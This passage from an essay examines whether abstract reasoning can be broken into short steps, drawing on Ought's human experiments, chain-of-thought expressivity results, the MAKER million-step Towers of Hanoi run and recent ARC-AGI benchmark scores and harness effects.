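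Assistants could suggest new ideas too, but Harth doubts that they would suggest good ones without knowing most of what the person at the top had learned. He concludes that finding the next subproblem is a large part of the work, perhaps most of it, and that this part mostly cannot be broken into pieces. He gave an 85 percent chance that Ought would fail to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who did not know the subject and had 30 minutes each. Before he began the essays, he would have said 50 to 60 percent.

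He is much more optimistic about dividing up the work of checking. Somebody who has forgotten nearly all their school mathematics can confirm that *x*² + *x* + 1 equals (*x* + ½)² + ¾, even if this is one line of an advanced proof that they could never follow. The line means the same thing with or without the rest of the proof. Quotations from a film review often change meaning out of context, which may be partly why Ought's judges struggled. Matrix problems are more like the proof. Once somebody proposes that every row contains one of each shape, a worker who sees only the shapes in one row can check whether that row fits in a second or two.

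### Pooling answers

A group can also do better than its members without dividing the problem, if each person tries the whole problem alone and the group gives the most popular answer. Suppose 40 percent of people choose the right option in a matrix problem with eight options, and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven. Each wrong option then gets less than 9 percent. In a vote among a hundred people, the right answer is almost certain to win, even though most voters are wrong.

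A group that votes can get a higher score on a whole test than any of its members. If three people each solve 70 percent of the problems, and their errors are independent, at least two of them will have the right answer on about 78 percent of the problems. But the group's high score isn't evidence that abstract reasoning can be broken into short pieces, because every voter who got a problem right either guessed or did all of the reasoning.

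Voting also can't supply an ability that the voters lack. If 30 percent choose the right figure and 45 percent choose a tempting one with the right shape but the wrong shading, adding voters makes the wrong answer more certain to win. In Ought's film study, the judges who saw no evidence gave 826 estimates, and combining these did not separate true claims from false ones.

Pooling could be more useful for finding ideas. Christiano suggested that a group could replace a flash of insight with a search, in which many people propose solutions and others check them. If one person in a hundred would think of grouping the figures in Carpenter's problem by direction, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 people will. The others only have to check it. This could make up for the weakness of individual workers on many IQ-test problems. But the proposers have to see enough of the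 grid to have the idea, and at least one of them needs some chance of thinking of it in the time allowed.

Pooling also makes it harder to interpret experiments like Relay. Every player could read the full problem, so a group might succeed because its fifth player happened to be good at that sort of problem and ignored the notes. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the same players the same problems to try alone, with the same ten-minute limit, and count how often at least one of them succeeded.

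## How far can a language model reason in short steps?

Ought's experiments with people suffered from too little practice and too few participants. Neither is much of an obstacle with a language model, because a program can run the same model on a million small questions. The model also already works in short steps. Each run of the network from input to output, called a *forward pass*, takes in a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a paragraph, the software adds each new token to the text and runs the model again. How far the model can reason this way depends on how much reasoning fits into one pass and what happens to errors over thousands of steps.

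### What fits in one forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer processes every position in the text at the same time. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) compare each layer to one parallel stage of a circuit. A layer can carry out a huge number of operations at once, but an operation that needs the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, which limits how long a chain of dependent operations can be. A longer question adds operations within each layer but doesn't raise this limit.

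He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this limit with a puzzle about a football whose pattern of panels looks the same in 60 orientations. The solver gets a list of rotations and has to say which orientation the ball ends up in. The order of the rotations matters, and a guess is right one time in 60. The researchers trained small transformers on this puzzle, showing them the correct orientation after every rotation to help them learn. In a single pass, a network with two layers could track about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

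These numbers are higher than the number of layers because a network can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of taking the rotations one at a time. This takes three rounds for 8 rotations and four for 16, so doubling the length of the list adds only one round. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will still need more rounds than the network can perform.

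The minute hand of a clock also has 60 positions. The order of its moves, such as 12 minutes forward and then 5 back, doesn't matter, so a network can add them all at once. In tests by He and colleagues, networks did an equivalent task perfectly in one pass with 128 moves, but did no better than chance with 128 rotations of the ball. A forward pass can therefore handle many operations as long as few of them depend on each other.

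Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation made no mistakes on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these notes with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, which is what guessing would give.

He and colleagues also found a puzzle that a shallow network can solve in principle, but the networks they trained without written steps had not learned the method and got it right only a quarter of the time. Sutskever's networks failed in a similar way on the parity of 31 digits. So a network's depth limits what it can do in one pass, and a trained model may fall well short of that limit.

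### What written steps add

A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes lets it run through all its layers again, on text that now includes its latest result. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much this adds to what the model can compute, depending on how many steps it can write.

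A language model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which means about 10 steps for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any reasoning problem where so few steps would help. With about one step per input token, a transformer can follow any procedure that keeps a running state, such as tracking the parity of a string of digits or the orientation of the ball. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps.

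Computer scientists state these results in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, a size that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, and gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority". AC⁰ is the same but without majority gates, so its circuits can't count very far. Computing the parity of a long string is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

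- Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that if the precision is constant, it can solve only problems in AC⁰.
- With a logarithmic number of steps, it stays within L, the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory.
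- With a linear number, it can recognise every regular language, which means every set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Some of these lie outside TC⁰ unless two classes that most researchers think are different turn out to be the same.
- With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

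Li and colleagues also proved that even a transformer with constant precision needs only *T* steps to solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had shown that transformers of constant size can solve some basic mathematical problems by writing out the derivation in ordinary notation.

These theorems are much like the argument from Turing's clerks. They prove that a suitable transformer exists, and some assume an idealised form of the network. They don't show that training will produce such a transformer, or that a model facing an unfamiliar matrix problem will write the steps needed to solve it. A polynomial number of steps is also too few to try every possible rule if the rules can get longer as the problems do.

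The limits on a single pass are also less relevant to IQ tests than they may seem, because they describe what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, and a matrix problem is small. A large enough network could in principle solve every problem of a given size in one pass, so only experiments can show what actual models can do.

### Answers without written steps

He and colleagues tested four open models on mathematics, the largest being Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced the reasoning with filler, and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition for school students, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. When they left the reasoning empty instead of using filler, Qwen3-32B solved none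 of the AIME problems.

The largest model solved the most MATH-500 problems without written steps, but the number of problems that required written steps was about the same across model sizes. Larger models apparently do more in one pass and also use written steps to solve problems that smaller models could not solve.

According to He and colleagues, the problems the models still solve when they answer immediately are the ones they can solve without any step-by-step computation. This may underestimate what they can do, because models that have learned to write long solutions have had little practice at answering immediately. The four models are also much smaller than the best current ones. But every model has a gap of more than 50 points on MATH-500, which is too large to attribute to a lack of practice.

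Questions that combine two facts are a simpler test. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer in one pass by recalling the year and then using it to look up the country. But it may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it gets the answer without recalling the year. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training.

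*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test that used invented facts, which no model could have seen before. The researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on these facts and asked questions that required two of them. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. So a model that knows two facts can sometimes combine them in a single pass, depending on how it learned them.

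A new matrix problem consists largely of relations that the solver has only just noticed, so a model that can't reliably combine two newly learned facts in one pass will probably need to write down at least some of what it finds. The comparison is imperfect because the model learned the invented facts during training, whereas the figures in a matrix problem are in front of the solver.

### A forward pass and a second of thought

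If Sutskever's rough count is right, ten layers of a network may allow about as many steps in a row as the brain can take in a tenth of a second, and a hundred layers about as many as it can take in a second. But a forward pass differs in several ways from a task that takes a person one second.

A language model can take in thousands of words in one pass, while a person reads perhaps four words in a second. But each pass can add only one token to the text. A person can see in a second that two figures match and one is darker. Writing this down takes several words, so the model would need several passes.

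Training also greatly affects how much a model can do in one pass, and practice affects people in a similar way. The eight-layer network from He and colleagues could combine about 110 rotations in one pass, which no person could do in a second. But the researchers then described the same puzzle to Qwen3-32B in ordinary language and gave it the result of every rotation from every orientation. Without written steps, it did no better than chance, even with only four rotations. With its full chain of thought, it got 62 percent right for four rotations and 29 percent for eight.

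Each pass in a chain of thought has access to the whole problem, everything the model has written so far, and some of the internal results of earlier passes. Chain of thought is therefore more like one person with a notepad than a team of isolated workers in a factored-cognition experiment. Qwen3-32B finds its own steps when it solves an AIME problem, but this is evidence about a single reasoner that can see everything.

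A closer match to a one-second task is a short question that a model answers in a fresh context, with room for a few sentences of working. Each answer takes many passes. Someone can chain thousands of these questions, as long as the errors don't ruin the result.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, every step has to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is *pⁿ*. A model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right has about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a model can make only about 7 errors per 10 million steps.

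Training a model to be that reliable would be very hard, but voting can get there with a model that is much worse. If three independent attempts each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This is an error rate of about 0.03 percent. A chain of 1,000 steps now succeeds about 74 percent of the time, compared with less than once in 20,000 attempts without voting. With seven attempts per step, the error rate falls to about 3.4 in 10 million, and even a chain of a million steps succeeds about 71 percent of the time. (The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong attempts agree with each other.)

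Voting helps much less when the errors are correlated. For example, a model might make errors 60 percent of the time on one hard step in every hundred and 0.4 percent of the time on the others, which still averages to about 1 percent. Three votes almost eliminate the errors on the ordinary steps. On the hard steps, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. The overall error rate falls only to about 0.65 percent, and a chain of 1,000 steps has almost no chance of finishing without an error.

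Voting among a model's attempts, like voting among people, corrects slips because they vary from one attempt to the next. It doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most attempts share, and one such misunderstanding is enough to ruin the result of a long chain of steps.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used these ideas in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Towers of Hanoi, the disk puzzle that Carpenter and colleagues had given to students. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, made all of these moves correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers.

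MAKER uses fresh calls to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of any other, then puts the new position in the prompt for the next move.

If the lead required is *k* votes and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

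1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1-mini made an error on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35 percent chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three about 99.9 percent. Each extra vote in the lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, which allows a task about a thousand times longer. The amount of voting needed therefore stays manageable as tasks grow.

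The method works because each worker's task is so small. If each worker had to make 10,000 moves in a row instead of one, with an error rate of one in a thousand, only about one attempt in 22,000 would be free of mistakes. MAKER would then need an enormous number of attempts before several perfect ones agreed. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per worker. This is a good argument for breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces, if someone knows how to do it.

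Correlated errors nearly caused trouble. Before the main run, the researchers tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times, but that sample was too small to reveal rare problems. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. This happened mostly when the model had written a long, confused answer or used the wrong format. MAKER discarded such answers and asked again, which removed many of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

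### How much MAKER was given

Meyerson and colleagues supplied almost everything except the individual moves. They decided that one move was one step, wrote the strategy into every worker's instructions, chose what information to pass on, and built software to track the position. They acknowledge this, and distinguish *insight*, coming up with ideas and plans, from *execution*, following them. They designed the experiment to test only execution.

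The students in Carpenter and colleagues' study made errors most often on moves that required new subgoals. MAKER's workers need only the strategy, the current position and the last move, so they never have to set up a subgoal. A well-known strategy of this type alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Breaking the puzzle up this way therefore removed much of what had made it a test of reasoning for the students.

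When the researchers didn't provide a strategy, the language models most often suggested the same one that MAKER used, so the model could probably have supplied the strategy too. But the Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle, and a model can recall a method for it from the many explanations in its training data. In people, psychologists would count this kind of recall as crystallized intelligence.

MAKER is strong evidence that language models can carry out a very long series of subtasks when the problem has already been broken down for them, but it doesn't show whether they can break down an unfamiliar problem themselves.

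### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi because researchers at Apple had used it in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to question whether models can reason. The paper compared models that write long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3, on puzzles of increasing size. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. On the Towers of Hanoi, success fell to zero soon after five or six disks.

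The researchers took this as a sign that reasoning models have the same fundamental limits as other models and just reach them later. But each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate would produce a very similar steep fall. With a 1 percent chance of error on every move, a model would solve the puzzle 73 percent of the time with five disks, 53 percent with six, 8 percent with eight and almost never with ten. We can't tell from such a collapse alone whether a model has stopped understanding the puzzle or has made a slip somewhere in a long list of moves.

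*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is a reply whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the tests treated limits on how much a model can write as limits on reasoning, and counted models as failing on puzzles that had no solution. It also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Towers of Hanoi takes a huge number of moves, but someone who knows the method never has to search for one, while a puzzle with a much shorter solution may require a long search. To separate "reasoning from typing", the reply recommends accepting other kinds of answer, which could include a short program that prints the moves.

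Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve the puzzle but say that this misses the point of their test, which was whether a model can carry out a long task by itself. They also note that models often fail at long tasks even when given a correct plan. The Apple researchers were right to draw attention to this weakness, but MAKER makes their broader conclusion harder to defend. A small model that solved the puzzle with 20 disks must have been able to do each step, though it needed a fresh start at each move and a way to correct its mistakes.

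Neither side's results provide much evidence about fluid intelligence, because the puzzle tests whether a solver can repeat a known rule. Solving a matrix problem requires discovering the rule.

### When models choose the subtasks

EleutherAI, a research group, found the same contrast on a small scale in the first experiments on splitting problems for language models, an approach called factored cognition. In one task, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had to work out nested sums such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. It got 15 percent of the simplest sums right after ten examples that showed only the answers, and 66 percent after ten that showed every step. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 1.6 and 17 percent. Padding the question with blank spaces to the same length didn't help, so the extra computing time doesn't explain the improvement.

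EleutherAI then tried mathematical word problems with five possible answers. GPT-3 scored between 21 and 22 percent, hardly better than guessing, whether or not the examples included solutions. The data were messy, but EleutherAI also suggested that the solutions left out the step of getting from the story to the calculation. A solver has to realise, for example, that a question about a journey calls for multiplying speed by time. Unlike the sums, the word problems had no single routine that GPT-3 could copy from the examples.

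GPT-3 is long out of date, and small open models now solve much harder problems, including AIME problems, with a chain of thought. This shows that current models can often make such leaps by themselves, but not whether isolated workers could.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of isolation more directly in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They had a model write its own subquestions after seeing examples. For the question of whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the subquestions were what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big the pouch is. In one version, the model answered the subquestions in the same context as the original question. In another, it answered each one in a separate context and then combined the answers.

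Averaged over four sets of questions, the model got 79.7 percent right when it saw examples but answered directly, and 86.0 percent with an ordinary chain of thought. When it divided each question into subquestions, it got 85.6 percent if it answered them in a single context and 81.8 percent if it answered them in separate ones. Dividing the question therefore barely lowered accuracy, but answering the subquestions separately lost about two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning. The researchers thought this loss might be acceptable, because separating the subquestions made the written steps a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

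These were mostly factual questions, and their wording often made the subquestions obvious. Isolation would probably hurt performance more on a matrix problem, where a solver may need to see the whole grid before knowing which parts to ask about.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend MAKER so that the model also divides the task. Some workers propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others vote on which proposal to use. This repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve directly, and further workers vote on the combined solutions. The researchers report promising results in preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, which is notoriously difficult for transformers.

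Here the model comes closer to finding the decomposition itself than it did in the million-move solution. But models are trained on many explanations of long multiplication, so it may only need to recall how to divide the task. The researchers leave the general case to future work and say that finding a decomposition may be infeasible for some important problems. They hope that problems can usually be split into steps that workers can still express in language, since every computation in a language model already consists of primitive operations on a chip. That is true of any computation, though, so it doesn't help in choosing the first subquestion.

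Voting may also work less well for choosing how to split a problem than for choosing a move. Two good splits can look quite different, so the software can't simply count identical answers. Someone also has to judge a split before knowing whether its pieces will help solve the problem. In Carpenter's problem with rectangles, curves and lines, the misleading split by kind of figure would probably win the vote.

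## Have AI systems solved IQ-style puzzles by breaking them into steps?

The researchers who built MAKER gave every worker a strategy for the Towers of Hanoi. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) its own rule, so that nobody could supply a strategy in advance. The best scores on the second version of the test rose from about 3 percent in May 2025 to nearly 96 percent in November 2026. AI systems can now find many rules that nobody has given them, but the scores alone don't show whether they do so by breaking the puzzles into steps.

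### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He treats skill as the output of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. If two people play chess equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first seems more intelligent by this definition. A program that beats them both after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than either.

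His formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without the weights for different tasks, it is roughly the average over many tasks of

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it sees while learning. On this definition, a system gets less credit for using a decomposition that it was given. For example, if a programmer tells it to look at shape, number and shading, that list is a prior.

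*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but treats it as at least one sign of intelligence. Chollet's definition is also close to what psychologists mean by fluid intelligence.

### A puzzle with two rules

According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the second version of the ARC puzzles, the "before" and "after" grids have up to 30 rows and columns, and each square has one of ten colours. Solvers need only elementary knowledge, such as what an object is or how to count.

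Here is a made-up puzzle that combines two rules. In the first pair's "before" grid, a red bar three squares long and a blue bar two squares long sit in the middle of a black grid, with a single green square in the top left corner. In the "after" grid, both bars are on the bottom row and the red bar has turned green. In the second pair, a yellow bar of four squares and a red bar of two squares start below a pink corner square. Afterwards, both are on the bottom row and the yellow bar has turned pink.

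After the first pair, a solver might guess that red bars turn green. The second pair rules this out, because its red bar stays red. The solver has to notice that the longer bar changes colour in both pairs and that the new colour comes from the corner. They also have to stop thinking of the corner square as one more object, since it doesn't fall. If the new grid has a blue bar of five squares, a yellow bar of three and a red corner square, both bars drop and the blue one turns red.

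This puzzle could be split between two workers, with one finding where the bars go and the other finding which bar changes colour. But if the bars could land on top of each other and the upper one changed colour, the second worker would need to know how the bars fell before choosing which to recolour. ARC-AGI-2 has more puzzles with several interacting rules than the first version, and fewer that a program can solve by nearly trivial means.

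### The scores since 2024

In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) described the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark as still unbeaten after five years, although the best score on its private puzzles had risen from 33 to 55.5 percent that year. Many models now score 98.5 percent.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent at 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was not restricted to the competition's hardware, scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle. By July 2026, the best score was above 92 percent.

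ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures intelligence by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a new game. To beat the test, an AI system has to be at least as efficient as people on games it has never seen. The table gives some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

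| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small solves about four in five of the puzzles that provide all the information at the start, but makes very little progress in the games. A player has to decide what to try, remember what happened and use it later. The ability to find a rule in a complete set of examples evidently doesn't guarantee any of these skills. The comparison is rough, though, because scores on the games also depend heavily on the software around the model.

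### How the systems find a rule

The highest-scoring models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out the steps for each problem. On the puzzle with the bars, a model might list the shapes, guess that red turns green, check the second pair, then drop that guess and compare the lengths instead. In the test where Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent, it could use up to 64,000 tokens for this kind of thinking.

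Other systems search for a short computer program that turns each "before" into its "after". For the bars, the program might be "drop every bar, then give the longest one the colour of the corner". The number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 50 possible operations, there are 2,500 programs of two operations and 6.25 million of four. Chollet and colleagues credit much of the progress in 2024 to neural networks that guided the search towards likely programs. They also credit test-time training, in which a system adjusts its network on the puzzle's own examples before answering.

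In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a search program that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time on each. They wrote the program's pattern-matchers to reflect basic knowledge of objects and shapes, so they supplied part of the breakdown into steps themselves.

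A third group of systems drafts a rule, then repeatedly tests it on the examples and revises it to fix the errors. Suppose the first draft only drops the bars. In the first pair, it gets every square right except the three in the longer bar, so the system can keep the dropping and work on the colour. It can solve the rule in parts, as with the combination lock whose dials click one at a time. ARC Prize reported that the top refinement system at the end of 2025 used Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

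The developers of such a system supply the routine of proposing, testing and revising, but not the rule or its parts. Models that reason at length can follow the same routine by themselves. GPT-5.6 and its successors score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without a refinement system built around them by an outside team.

### One small step, many times over

*Less is More*, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the top paper award in the 2025 competition and describes the Tiny Recursive Model. The model repeatedly applies the same small network to a draft answer, improving it a little each time, so it seems at first to be the best case for chaining short steps. According to ARC Prize, it has about 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. An earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, also goes over its answer repeatedly.

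Repeatedly revising a draft answer may not be what matters most. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes an ordinary small transformer that does about as well, scoring 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. He trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the examples in the test puzzles but not their answers. The model still writes its answer one square at a time, but it doesn't need to keep revising a complete draft.

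A larger model of this type did much better on the first version of the test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. One explanation is that a network can learn to recognise many single rules but needs explicit intermediate steps to combine them. The high scores of models that write long chains of thought fit this explanation, but those models are also vastly larger and trained on far more data, so the comparison can't show how much the written steps contribute.

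### What the model keeps between moves

The ARC-AGI-3 games are a better test because researchers have run the same model on them with different amounts of memory between moves. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and repeated attempts. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* pointed out that ARC Prize's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

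OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI found that the model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to work out the game afresh. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup to make comparisons between companies fair.

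ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own method of managing context, which for OpenAI means keeping the hidden reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the best scores of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September, were 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The scores of nearly 100 percent in the table above probably also come from the second kind of harness, since Astra's does.

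With the Standard harness, Astra is in much the same position as the players in Ought's relay, who could read what earlier players had left but couldn't ask them what they had been thinking. Astra makes every move, so the 37-point gap can't be due to a weaker player taking over. The gap suggests that a reasoner's thinking is hard to put into notes, even when the same reasoner writes and reads them.

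The gap doesn't measure this loss precisely, though. Astra also scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter when testers set its reasoning effort to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. With effort set to "none", there should be little long deliberation to preserve, so much of the advantage may come from a better record of the game, or from working in the format OpenAI trained the model in. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the preserved state is hidden.

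More thinking did help when Astra had only its notes, raising its score with the Standard harness from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 54.8 at high and 62.7 at maximum. Notes can therefore hold much of the information Astra needs, and a model trained to write them for this purpose might do better. But each move could still involve a long chain of thought, so even the Standard harness does not test one-second tasks.

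### Matrix problems and the Wechsler tests

ARC puzzles resemble IQ-test problems but are not the same. In the 2018 study that Houser wrote about, DeepMind researchers trained neural networks on a large number of computer-generated matrix problems, then tested them on new ones. The best network did fairly well when the new problems resembled the training problems, but much worse when, for example, they used features outside the range it was trained on. Those networks were trained to solve one kind of problem, whereas current language models are often given puzzles without such specific training.

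*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used IQ tests. Clinical psychologists scored the models' answers against the norms for people. The models were at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which includes matrix problems and visual puzzles, all were below the 1st percentile except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 81, at about the 10th percentile.

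These results are weak evidence about current models, because the researchers gave the Wechsler tasks to models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The high scores for working memory are also easy to misread, because a model can look back at a list of digits in its prompt, while a person who hears the list has to remember it. Keeping track of an unfamiliar game over hundreds of moves is much more demanding.

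The researchers tested later models on their own set of 428 questions, the AIQ Benchmark. Among Google's models, the odds of a right answer were more than 50 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the older model had a 30 percent chance of getting a question right, the newer one would have a chance of about 96 percent. The researchers did not give these later models the Wechsler tasks, so the gains can't be converted into human percentiles.

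One comparison in the benchmark separates a model's reasoning from its ability to interpret images. The researchers wrote questions about balanced scales, in which the solver must work out which combination of shapes weighs the same as another. Each model took one version with pictures of the scales and another that described them in words. Later models came close to mastering the written version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. They also made little progress at spotting what was missing from an image.

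A description of a picture already separates it into shapes and gives their positions. Carpenter and colleagues gave their two programs similar help by typing in descriptions of the figures. ARC puzzles also normally reach a language model as text, with a symbol for every square. The model still has to group the squares into objects and decide which objects matter, but it doesn't have to pick out the individual squares from an image. A model with a near-perfect ARC score might therefore still struggle with a printed matrix problem.

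### Practice, cost and lucky answers

The most serious objection to the ARC scores is that developers may have trained their models on very similar puzzles, which they can generate by the millions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of a kind of overfitting that depends on what a model already knows, and *ARC-AGI-3* notes that fixed sets of puzzles are vulnerable to overfitting. Cognizant's small model, which was trained only on ARC data, shows how much such training can achieve.

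Vakde thinks that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If so, a solver only needs to combine familiar concepts in new ways. In principle, it could do this with a fixed list of features and rules and a good way of searching through their combinations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the benchmark might measure aptitude for one class of abstraction puzzle instead of general intelligence.

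The games only partly address this. Each one is new to the player, and the rules of one game don't carry over directly to the next. But the score counts only the moves a model makes after it starts a game, while Chollet's formula would also count the experience it gained from training on other games against it. A model that has practised on 100,000 home-made games still gets full credit on ARC-AGI-3 if it needs few moves on the new one. People also have decades of experience, including with video games, so it's hard to say what a fair comparison would be.

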